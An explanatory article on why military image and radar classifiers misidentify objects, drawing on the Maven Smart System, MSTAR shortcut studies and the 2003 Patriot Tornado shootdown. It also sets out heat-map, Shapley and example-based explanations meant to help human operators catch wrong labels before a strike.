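# Explanations that help human operators catch misidentifications by military AI classifiers

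## What is the human operator asked to check?

Armed forces use image-recognition software to label objects in sensor data. The software includes a *classifier*, a model that assigns each object to one of a fixed set of classes, such as tank, patrol boat or civilian lorry. A wrong label, such as "warship" for a civilian vessel, is a *misidentification*. Before any use of force, a human *operator* normally reviews the classifier's output and can accept it, reject it or investigate it. Designers can give the operator an *explanation*, which is information shown with the label about why the classifier assigned it or how far to rely on it.

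Operators usually see these labels in a *decision-support system*, software that gives a military decision-maker analyses or recommendations. Such systems have existed for decades, and Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) note in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that the older ones followed rules programmers had written in advance. An officer who doubted such a system's figure for an aircraft's range could check the formula, the fuel level and the speed. A classifier that has learned from thousands of images has no such readable formula, so an operator who doubts a label needs another way to decide whether to believe it. Nadibaidze and colleagues also warn that having a human "in the loop" does not guarantee the quality of human judgement.

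### From sensor to decision

In 2023, Christopher Chabrier-Montijo, a targeting officer in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, described the steps from image to firing unit in the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*. BAS-T (Broad Area Surveillance – Targeting) is a set of computer-vision models that search photographic and radar satellite images over hundreds of kilometres at a time. In a hypothetical case, a satellite passes over a road where a long, heavy vehicle has stopped.

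The software starts with *detection*, marking a region of the image that probably holds an object of interest. *Classification* then assigns the object to a class, and Chabrier-Montijo's examples include mobile missile launchers, towed artillery pieces, radars and surface vessels. Many models do both in a single pass, but the two steps can fail separately, so a model that detects a vehicle everyone had overlooked may still put it in the wrong class. The classifier is also limited to a fixed list of classes. If the list doesn't include cranes, it will put a mobile crane in whichever class fits best, unless the developers have built in a "none of these" option.

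With the label comes a *confidence score*, the number a classifier attaches to each class. In many classifiers it arises as follows. The model computes a raw score z for every class from the pixels, and a standard formula called softmax turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

p(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose the raw scores for the vehicle on the road are 4.0 for missile launcher, 3.0 for civilian lorry, 1.5 for radar and 1.0 for towed artillery. The formula gives 0.67, 0.25, 0.05 and 0.03. An operator would then see something like "launcher, 67%", perhaps without the 25% for the lorry. The 0.67 is a two-in-three chance of being right only if the classifier has good *calibration*, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 670 of every 1,000 labels scored at 0.67 are correct. The formula doesn't guarantee this, so developers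 have to test it, and a classifier that passes on one kind of terrain can fail on another.

The detection next appears on a shared display, which in the XVIII Airborne Corps the artillery's intelligence officer and the imagery analysts see at the same time. Analysts accept or reject what the model has marked. The staff then check the remaining detections against documents the commander has already approved: a list of the targets most worth striking, standards for selecting them and guidance on how to attack them. A tool called Target Workbench ranks the results and sends them to an artillery fire-control system or an air operations centre. Because the priority lists and attack guidance are organised by type of target, a wrong class that the analysts miss affects every later step, and the staff may be discussing how soon to strike a lorry that the model has labelled a launcher.

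Operators can accept or reject a classification quickly, but investigating it takes time they may not have. They must look at older images of the same spot, compare the photograph with radar or intercepted signals, or wait for another pass. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study of the same corps, reports that army leaders hope for 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting both the targets chosen and the targets dismissed. The corps' targeting cell had roughly 20 people. If they shared the work evenly, each would have 72 seconds per decision, and less if only some of them were reviewing images. The corps rehearses this pace in its "1,000 Decisions an hour" exercises, in which, according to the Field Artillery Association, organisers stress the analysts by injecting thousands of detections within a given area.

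### The Maven Smart System

The display in these exercises was the Maven Smart System, the best-documented example of a classifier's output reaching operators in a working military system. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, at first mainly to sift drone video. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, distinguishes the system from the wider Maven programme, which includes the models that recognise targets automatically. News reports tend to conflate the two. The Maven Smart System is a software platform, built by the data company Palantir, that combines those models' output with many other feeds on one map. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

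Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report, lists enemy vehicles, buildings and weapons stockpiles among the things the system detects. Potential targets appear on the screen in yellow boxes. Nadibaidze and colleagues add that blue boxes mark no-strike zones such as civilian infrastructure. According to CSIS's description of the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user can select a yellow box, compare the aircraft or guns within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack from the same screen. In a simpler early exercise in the summer of 2020, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), a program scanned satellite pictures and picked out a decommissioned tank. It prompted soldiers at a command post at Fort Liberty in North Carolina to confirm the choice, and once they had,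 the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

A person approves at least two things, the label and the strike, and the official assurances are mostly about the strike. Palantir says that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions", as Lyngaas reported for CNN in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. Both statements can be true while the person who approves the strike relies on a class label that nobody examined closely. CSIS argues that the platform can speed up targeting without loss of rigour or judgement, but its evidence is about speed and staffing, mainly that the corps' cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. That comparison does not show how many wrong labels the 20 would catch.

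Some operators now see a classifier's labels only indirectly, through a summary. The platform includes large language models, which can take in thousands of detections and find patterns in them over time, a former chief technology officer of Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has said in an interview cited by CSIS. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* that when algorithms are chained together in this way, their flaws feed into one another. An operator who reads a summary reporting a build-up of launchers has no box around each supposed launcher to check and reject.

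Many of the people looking at yellow boxes will not be imagery specialists, because use of Maven has spread fast. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior Pentagon official who said it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran began. Another official said that Maven had helped the US military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of that war, or about 340 a day. In March, the Deputy Defense Secretary ordered that the system become a permanent budgeted programme by the end of September. In October, the Marine Corps opened it to every command, including the reserves (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* describes plans for a standard eight-hour, hands-on course for soldiers who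 will operate it.

### Two errors with different costs

A classifier can mistake a civilian object for a military one, or a military object for a civilian one. If it labels a civilian vehicle military and the operator accepts the label, the people inside may die, and no later correction can undo that. If it labels a missile launcher a lorry, the launcher can still fire. The harm from this second error is less certain, because the launcher may never fire or another sensor may find it later, but it can be much larger. The crew of a ship may also have no later chance to correct the error if the misidentified object is an attack boat closing on them.

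In elementary decision theory, the operator's standard of proof should depend on the relative harm of the two possible errors. Let p be the probability that the object is military, A the harm of treating a civilian object as military, and B the harm of treating a military object as harmless. Treating the object as military does less expected harm only if (1 − p) × A is smaller than p × B, which is equivalent to p > A / (A + B). If the harms are equal, p must exceed 0.5. If striking a civilian vehicle is nine times as bad as letting a launcher go, p must exceed 0.9. Even if the 0.67 for the vehicle on the road is perfectly calibrated, it is high enough only in the first case. This calculation omits the legal duty to spare civilians, which binds commanders regardless of the result, and the option of investigating, which is often best when p is in the middle range and there is time.

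The errors also differ in how visible they are. A civilian vehicle labelled as military gets a yellow box, which prompts the operator to review it, but a launcher labelled as a lorry may get no box, leaving the operator nothing to reject. Explanations attached to flagged targets can therefore help much more with false alarms than with missed threats.

Software can correctly detect a vehicle without establishing who is in it, as a 2019 strike in Syria shows. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts that during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha, Maven's software detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died. A third, who lost an arm, told the broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his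 claim. Maven's part in the strike became public only in 2026, through a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. The number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that its algorithms aided remains secret (Shabibi, 2026, *Maven's dawn*), so outsiders cannot work out how often either error occurs.

Operators add their own errors to the classifier's. *Automation bias* is following automated advice when it is wrong. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) describe untrained users who assume that the system knows best even when their own judgement disagrees, and they think the danger is greatest when a task involves combining large amounts of data, because people regard computers as better at that. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite error, rejecting automated advice when it is right. Explanations need to help operators tell wrong labels from right ones, because an explanation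 that made them suspicious of every label would prevent automation bias but lead them to reject correct detections.

### Who reads the explanation

An engineer debugging a classifier looks for patterns of failure and has days to compare thousands of images. The engineer also uses analysts' accept and reject decisions. Probasco describes soldiers who noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed and who worked with the developers to improve it. A technical explanation that takes an hour to interpret may work well for debugging.

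An investigator studies a single case after something has gone wrong, such as the strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab, and may have months to do it. Gary Corn, a former senior lawyer to the head of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that investigators in such a case would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on the output of any AI system behind it. To answer that, they need a record of what the operator saw at the time, including any explanation, and of what else was available.

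The operator has seconds or minutes to deal with one contact, and needs to know what could be wrong with its label and where to look to find out. A general account of how the model works is of little use in that time, and so is a full record. The operator's needs matter most in what follows because the operator can still catch an error in this label before anyone acts on it.

Suppose the vehicle on the road is a civilian lorry carrying a length of pipe, which the classifier has mistaken for a missile canister. Beside the label "launcher", the display shows the score of 0.67, a heat map covering the whole vehicle, and a note that its length and number of axles match those of a launcher. All of this is accurate, but nothing on the screen mentions the pipe, which the operator might have recognised on a second look at the image. An explanation can look complete and still leave out the feature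 that the classifier misread, and an operator who finds it convincing may be worse off than one who had no explanation.

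## Why do military classifiers misidentify objects?

The operator can see the pipe on the lorry, but classifiers also go wrong because of things elsewhere in the image, or not in the image at all. This follows from how they learn. Developers supply labelled examples, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its labels match the supplied ones as closely as possible. Any pattern that separates the classes in the training images reduces the error, so it can influence the label, whether it comes from a gun barrel or a patch of grass.

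The trained model also returns a label for every input, however unfamiliar. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) compares training to fitting a curve through scattered points. The curve runs close to the truth where the points are dense, but it also has a value where there are no points. Nothing about that value shows that it has no data behind it.

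### Shortcuts in the background

A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the class in the training data but has no real connection to what the object is. According to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), a classifier that relies on shortcuts typically does well on standard tests but fails in harder, more realistic conditions.

For military vehicles, the best evidence comes from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which sends out pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes into an image. SAR works at night and through cloud. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points with a dark radar shadow behind it, on a speckled background called clutter. People without training cannot tell one vehicle from another in these images, so they have little chance of overruling the software by eye.

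The usual test for these classifiers is MSTAR, a set of radar images that the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA produced in 1995 and 1996. Its ten standard classes include tanks, armoured personnel carriers, a lorry and a bulldozer. More than half of studies in the field still use MSTAR, according to *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduced a larger and more varied dataset. Modern networks label about 99% of the MSTAR test images correctly.

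Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured how much of such a score depends on the vehicle. Shaya trained a standard image network on complete images, then trained fresh copies on images with either the vehicle covered by a black square or everything outside that square blacked out. Each copy was tested on images masked the same way as its training images. The square had a fixed size so that it would not reveal the vehicle's size. The table shows the percentage of correct labels, averaged over three training runs.

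| Test | Full image | Vehicle removed | Only the vehicle's square shown | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1 | 73.3–74.9 | 98.5 | 10 |
| ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | 90.8 | 63.3 | 87.3 | 2.5 |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8 | 6.9 | 30.8 | 2.5 |

The lower MSTAR figure, 73.3%, comes from a mask that left only a 16-pixel-wide frame of ground around the edge of the image. A smaller mask gave 74.9%, so the information about the class is spread through the background rather than concentrated around the vehicle. In ATRNet-STAR, which covers 40 types of civilian vehicle, the vehicles are not always centred, so the position of the mask might have revealed the class. Shaya tested this with a network that saw only the position, and it scored 5.2%, far below the 63.3% scored on the masked images.

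The ground around a vehicle in the MSTAR images can reveal the vehicle's type, partly because different types were imaged at different sites. In the images used in *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Ramirez, Overman and colleagues, 2026), three types of personnel carrier and infantry fighting vehicle came from Redstone Arsenal in Alabama in 1995, and the other eight classes came from Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in 1996. A network that recognised the site could rule out every class from the other site. But if the 11 classes are equally common, knowing the site alone raises expected accuracy only from 9% to 18%, so there must be finer differences within each site. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) identifies one such difference, a ratio of vehicle brightness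 to ground brightness that varies by class in the same way in training and test images. The records that might fully explain how the ground reveals a vehicle's type are not public.

A network pretrained on radar images also relied on the ground. Shaya repeated the test with SARATR-X, a model that other researchers had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. With the vehicle removed, it scored 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on ATRNet-STAR, four to six points above the network pretrained on ordinary photographs. The two networks scored practically the same on full images, so the difference would not show up in the usual benchmark figure.

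### Does the network use what is there?

The background-only score in the MSTAR row, about 73%, measures how much information about the class the background contains, because that network was trained only on backgrounds. It does not show that a network trained on full images gets about 73 of its 99 points from the background. That network could in principle ignore the background entirely, because the vehicle's square is enough for 98.5%. To find out what a trained network uses, researchers have to keep the network fixed and change the images they feed it.

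For their 2021 paper *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues trained a network on complete MSTAR images, then blacked out the vehicle, its radar shadow or the clutter (the surrounding ground) in the test images. Hiding the vehicle cut accuracy from 98% to 27%, and hiding only the clutter cut it almost as much, to 33%. With the clutter hidden, accuracy for the T-72 tank fell from 97% to 17%, even though the tank and its shadow were still fully visible, while accuracy for the ZSU air-defence vehicle stayed at 99%. A single network can therefore depend heavily on the background for one class and hardly at all for another, and a general statement about its reliability would hide this difference from the operator.

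One weakness of masking is that accuracy may fall because an image with a black hole in it is unlike anything the network met in training, rather than because the image lacks information. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect on everyday photographs in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of each image, the accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. Networks retrained on the damaged images reached 63.5%, so most of the useful information was still there. Retraining makes the damaged images familiar but produces a different network, and *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) warns that findings about the new network may not hold for the original.

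Some of the fall from 98% to 33% is therefore probably an artefact. The result for the BTR-70 personnel carrier is harder to dismiss, because the network still labelled 70% of these images correctly with both the vehicle and its shadow blacked out. The strangeness of the images doesn't readily explain correct answers, unless the network defaults to one class when it is unsure. Belloni and colleagues suspect it may do that with the ZIL lorry, which scored 97% on clutter alone, but defaulting to ZIL would not produce correct answers for the BTR-70. Together with Shaya's retrained networks, this is good evidence that MSTAR backgrounds contain information about the class and that at least some classifiers use it.

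By contrast, *Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP* (2022) used heat maps of influential regions and reports that a network trained on MSTAR relied only on the vehicle, not on clutter. Yet an earlier study by Heiligers and Huizing, which Shaya cites, applied one of the same heat-map methods to another network and found that it relied on clutter for six of the ten classes. The two networks may really have differed in what they relied on. Given this disagreement, a finding about one classifier cannot replace a test of the one an operator is using.

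### A change of scene

A shortcut does no visible harm while the background stays the same, which is why test scores can be so high. The last row of the table shows the effect of changing the background. The network was trained on vehicles on sandstone and bare soil, then tested on vehicles in factory, urban and woodland scenes. It scored 96.8% on held-out images from the familiar scenes but only 22.8% in the new ones. Blacking out the surroundings in both training and testing raised the score in the new scenes to 30.8%, so the background, which had helped in the familiar scenes, was misleading the network in the new ones.

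That gain of eight points is only a small part of the loss. Even the network that was given just the square around the vehicle fell from 94.7% to 30.8%. But that square measured 80 by 80 pixels, and the typical box around a vehicle was 45 by 45, so over two-thirds of the network's input was still ground. Shaya's figures show that background misleads the classifier in new scenes, but not how much of the remaining loss is also due to background. Dong, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, cropped MSTAR images more tightly, to 40 by 40 pixels, and found that accuracy declined steadily as they included more ground.

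When the sensor changes along with the scene, a classifier can stop distinguishing classes altogether. Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, trained models on images of civilian ships from one radar satellite, with a resolution of about 20 metres, and tested them on images from another, with a resolution of about 1.5 metres. One model labelled almost everything "cargo". It identified 99.8% of the cargo ships correctly but no tankers or fishing vessels, and its overall accuracy was still 64.5% because cargo ships made up 64.5% of the test set. An operator who knew only the overall accuracy would not know that the "cargo" label was useless for telling ship types apart.

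Measurements on imagery from real wars are scarcer. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, tested a general-purpose vision model on 289 military vehicles cropped from three videos filmed in Ukraine. The model labelled 81% correctly in the first video, 45% in the second and 88% in the third. The study links the spread to video quality, and lists bad weather, smoke, camouflage and partly hidden objects as conditions that can make such models less accurate. The sample is small, and the model had not been trained specifically on these vehicles. Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024, and that Air Force Times repeated in 2026, also show lower accuracy in poor conditions for Maven. It correctly identified about 60% of objects overall, against 84% for human analysts, but under 30% in conditions such as bad weather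 or poor visibility. The figures are old and Maven has changed a good deal since, but they suggest that overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well a classifier will perform in such conditions.

### Unfamiliar viewing angles

Images of the same vehicle from the side and from above share few pixels. In radar images, the length of the shadow and the parts that reflect most strongly also depend on the *depression angle*, the angle below the horizontal at which the radar points.

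Shaya tested this on ATRNet-STAR, which has images at 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. Each network trained on 230 images per class, taken at one, two or three of the angles, and was then tested on vehicles at an angle not included in its training. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Networks trained on a single angle scored 83–89% at that angle.

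Training on a wider mix of angles did not help. When test images were 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, networks scored 57.9% after training at one angle and 56.3% after training at three. The amount of data was fixed, so each extra angle left fewer images from the most useful one. A wider mix might help with much more data, but Shaya did not test this. Since the system records the viewing angle of every image, Shaya proposes that software compute the gap between that angle and the nearest training images of each candidate class, and send the image to an analyst when the gap is large.

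The US Air Force had a similar problem with an experimental target recogniser. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021) reports the account of Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official. The program had been trained on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. When it was given data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence. The angle, the sensor and the number of missiles had all changed, so the test cannot show which change caused the errors. It shows that a confidence score can stay high when a change in conditions makes a classifier much less accurate, and an operator who relied on the score would have had no warning.

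### Objects missing from training

Gaps in training data, such as a missing class for mobile cranes, are hard to avoid in military work. The Defense One article points out that developers of driverless cars can photograph as many pedestrians as they need, but pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are much harder to get. Just Security's *The Machine Got it Wrong?* gives the example of a system meant to spot armed adults that may have had no training images of children holding sticks.

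A gap in training data can do more harm when it affects only some vehicle types than when it affects all of them. Shaya trained a network on images of 30 vehicle types at both 15 and 60 degrees, and of ten other types at 15 degrees only, then tested it on those ten at 60 degrees. Shaya rotated the groups so that each of the 40 types was left out at 60 degrees in turn. Accuracy on the left-out types was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no type had any training images at 60 degrees, so better coverage of the other vehicles made the network worse at recognising these. The network labelled 89.5% of the images of left-out types as one of the 30 well-covered types, compared with the 75% expected from random guessing.

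Shaya's explanation is that the network learned a shortcut, treating the look of a steep view as evidence for the 30 types it had seen from that angle. Users would be slow to notice because the network would seem fairly competent at 60 degrees, where it identified the well-covered types correctly 68.6% of the time. The effect shrinks with the gap. At 15 degrees, accuracy on the missing types dropped only from 71.0% to 68.6%.

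A low confidence score might not reveal an object outside the classifier's listed classes, because softmax only compares those classes with each other and can give one a high score even when none fits well. Awais and colleagues removed one type of ship from training at a time, then measured how often a randomly chosen ship of that type received a lower confidence score than a randomly chosen ship of a type used in training. A result of 50% is no better than chance. With fishing vessels removed from one dataset, the best of six models reached 75%. With tankers removed from the other, the best model reached 42.5%, so the unknown tankers tended to receive higher confidence scores than familiar ships. Measuring how far an image lay from the training examples worked much better for those tankers, at 87.9%, but no better than chance for tankers in the first dataset.

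A more capable model does not necessarily prevent misidentification. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) reports that a stronger image-analysis component raised accuracy on known classes from 10.1% to 49.5%. But the classifier also confidently accepted more of the unknown objects that resembled known ones, 86.9% compared with 48.4% before.

### Look-alikes and deception

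Some errors do come from the object. In a laboratory dataset of scale models, Belloni and colleagues' network had more trouble with the T-64 and T-72 tanks than with an infantry fighting vehicle because the two tanks look so alike. Confusing one tank with another will often matter less than confusing a tank with a tractor, but civilian vehicles can also resemble military ones. *Quantum-Tunnelling Oscillators for Cognitive Modelling and Neural Computation* (2026) describes a network that tended to label civilian lorries as military when they had dark cabs or pulled long, green, roughly cylindrical loads. The paper acknowledges that the dataset was too small for firm conclusions, but the pattern is similar to that of the lorry with the pipe.

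The networks in the same study also classified a fire engine and a lorry with a red cab as military. Some of the training pictures showed tanks and artillery firing with a bright red flame, and the paper suggests that the networks may have learned to associate red with military vehicles. Nobody has tested this guess. If it is right, an operator would be unlikely to think of it, because to a person red paint suggests a fire engine.

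An opponent can cause errors deliberately. Camouflage hides or breaks up the features that a classifier relies on, and a decoy reproduces them where there is no weapon. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of a Ukrainian drone company, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because they are camouflaged. A good decoy appears on the operator's screen as a flagged target with all the expected parts, and an explanation that points to those parts will make it more convincing. A camouflaged launcher, like one mislabelled as a lorry, may never be flagged.

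### A rule-based error: the Tornado of 2003

Classifiers that don't use machine learning can also misidentify objects. Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a US Army Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The Patriot's older, rule-based classifier had identified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters.

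According to the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the system's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered an object's flight profile and other characteristics, including whether it answered an electronic "friend or foe" query. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists speed, range, altitude and angle of descent among the characteristics analysed. The criteria were very broad because the programmers had drawn on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent towards its base. It also did not answer the query. The inquiry concluded that its transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that might not have shown up in the cockpit.

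The battery's crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them and had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and did not focus on spotting false alarms. Much of their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so they lacked the wider air picture that might have shown them a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

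US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Britain's Ministry of Defence listed the transponder as one of several contributing factors, along with the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the crew's training and the planning of the aircraft's route. The British account fits the evidence better, since a missing reply was dangerous only if the criteria were loose enough to include a descending jet.

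Because the rules were readable, investigators could later identify which criteria were too broad. This did not help the crew, because the display showed them the conclusion, "anti-radiation missile", rather than the facts that decided it, which were that the aircraft was descending and sent no identification signal.

### Causes outside the object

An *error-prone feature* is one that a classifier tends to misread as a sign of the wrong class. The pipe is such a feature, and an operator may notice it on a second look at the image, but would not see that the label depended on bare soil around the vehicle or that the training library had no lorries seen from this steep an angle. People identify a vehicle by its parts, so they have no reason to suspect that the ground affected the label.

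## How are explanations of a classification made?

Software can show that a label depended on the ground in an image, for instance by covering the ground and recording how much the classifier's score changes. Most explanations of this sort are *post hoc*, meaning that a separate program computes them after the classifier has given only a label and a score. Some of these programs only need to run the classifier, while others read its internal numbers, which a manufacturer may keep secret. A few classifiers are built to produce the explanation themselves.

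### Heat maps

A *saliency map* is a heat map over the image that marks the regions with the most effect on a class score. The program takes in the image and the name of a class, such as "launcher", and colours those regions red. The map shows the operator where the evidence for "launcher" is, but the operator has to work out what that evidence is.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced one of the most widely used methods. It works on convolutional networks, which turn an image into a stack of small grids, each responding to a different visual pattern. For a chosen class, the program calculates how much the raw score would rise if the values in grid A_k rose slightly, and averages the result over the grid to get a weight, α_k. It then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero:

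map = max(0, Σ_k α_k × A_k)

This takes little more computation than a single run of the network, but the program needs access to the network's internals. The map is coarse, at 14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, so a small lorry may appear as one red patch with no separate mark for the pipe. Evidence against the class doesn't appear because the formula drops negative values.

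*A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) compares Grad-CAM with five related methods on radar images and evaluates them partly by how accurately their maps pick out the target. This standard is doubtful because if a network relied on the ground around the target, a map that accurately showed what it relied on would have to highlight the ground.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, made the same objection, pointing out that the road may really be part of the reason why a network labels something a car. Their method, Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation, needs no access to the network's internals. The program hides random parts of the image thousands of times, runs the classifier on each version and records the score. The importance of a pixel λ is then

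S(λ) ≈ [1 / (E[M] × N)] × Σ_i f(I ⊙ M_i) × M_i(λ)

Here, I is the image, N is the number of masks, and M_i is the i-th mask, which is 1 where the image stays visible and 0 where it is hidden. I ⊙ M_i is the masked image, f is the classifier's score for the chosen class, and E[M] is the average fraction of the image left visible. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) gives a simpler reading of the formula, in which a pixel's importance is, apart from some smoothing, the average score over all masks that leave it visible.

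The program makes each mask from a grid of 7 by 7 cells. It switches each cell on or off with equal probability, enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the image and shifts it by a random amount. Hiding single pixels at random would make the scores erratic and require far more masks. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another.

In a small example, the picture of the lorry with the pipe has three parts: the body of the lorry, the pipe and the ground. The scores below are invented, and the ground does not affect them.

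| Parts of the vehicle visible | Score for "launcher" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.11 |
| Body only | 0.29 |
| Pipe only | 0.41 |
| Body and pipe | 0.67 |

Each row stands for two masks, one with the ground visible and one with it hidden, so there are eight equally likely masks. The pipe is visible in the last two rows, and its importance is (0.41 + 0.67) / 2 = 0.54. The body gets (0.29 + 0.67) / 2 = 0.48. The ground is visible in one mask from each row, so it gets the average of all four scores, 0.37, even though it makes no difference to the score. A RISE value therefore doesn't measure a region's contribution, and only the differences between regions matter. The pipe would be the hottest region on this map, with the body nearly as hot.

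RISE can help locate a mistake. In a photograph used by Petsiuk and colleagues, a network recognised sheep but also reported a cow. The map for "cow" marked the one black sheep in the flock, perhaps because the training images had few black sheep. When the researchers deleted the most important pixels first, the class score fell somewhat faster with RISE's ranking than with Grad-CAM's, which suggests that RISE was better at finding the pixels the network used. RISE is slow, although one set of masked images is enough to make a map for every class, because each run of the classifier returns all the class scores. Some of its maps are also noisy, especially when objects differ in size.

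### Shares of the score

An operator may also want to know how much of a score came from the vehicle and how much from its surroundings. *Shapley values* answer this by dividing the score among regions of the image. They come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its players. Here the players are the regions, and v(S) is the classifier's score when only the regions in the set S are visible. The program adds the regions one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that region i makes when its turn comes:

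φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, n is the number of regions, and |S| is the number of regions in S. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the regions in S come before i. In the lorry example, the pipe adds 0.30 if it comes before the body and 0.38 if it comes after, so its Shapley value is 0.34. The body gets 0.22 and the ground gets zero. The three values add up to 0.56, the rise from 0.11 with the vehicle hidden to 0.67 with everything visible.

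Shaya's accuracies on the MSTAR radar images allow a calculation with real figures. With nothing visible, a guess among ten classes is right 10% of the time. Networks reached 74.9% with the background alone, 98.5% with the vehicle alone and 99.1% with both. The two shares are:

- background: ½ × [(74.9 − 10) + (99.1 − 98.5)] = 32.75 points
- vehicle: ½ × [(98.5 − 10) + (99.1 − 74.9)] = 56.35 points

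About 33 of the 89 points above chance go to the background and 56 to the vehicle. These shares are only an illustration and do not describe any one network, because Shaya trained a separate network for each kind of input. The 33 points are also an average of two very different numbers, the 64.9 points the background adds by itself and the 0.6 it adds once the vehicle is visible.

Li and colleagues had already calculated Shapley values within single networks in 2023. They divided each MSTAR image into the target, its radar shadow and the surrounding clutter, hid regions by replacing them with random noise, and expressed each region's value as a share of the total. Across eight networks, clutter's share ranged from 27% to 50%, and in four of them it was larger than the target's. The network with the highest test accuracy, 98.2%, also relied most on clutter, which had a share of 50% against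 27% for the target.

Li and colleagues randomised the ratio of vehicle to ground brightness so that it no longer indicated the class. Clutter's share then fell, but the larger networks still relied on the texture of the ground. The calculation used the score of the true class, which an operator does not know, so in the field the program would have to use the score of the predicted class or of another candidate class.

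The number of combinations doubles with each extra region, from 8 for three regions to 1,024 for ten, so an exact calculation for every pixel is impossible. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for medical images, even approximations require too much computation for pixels and can look noisy, but a small number of regions is manageable. Someone has to choose those regions in advance, and if one of them is "the vehicle", the result cannot single out the pipe.

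### Similar training examples

An explanation can also consist of pictures. The program finds the training images that the network treats as most similar to the new one and shows them to the operator side by side, with their labels.

Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, built classifiers in which similar images decide the label. The simplest version converts every image into a list of 2,048 numbers, finds the 20 training images whose lists are closest to the new image's, and chooses the most common class among them. The user sees up to five of these 20 images. By contrast, when a program looks up similar images to explain a separate classifier's label, those images may have had nothing to do with the decision.

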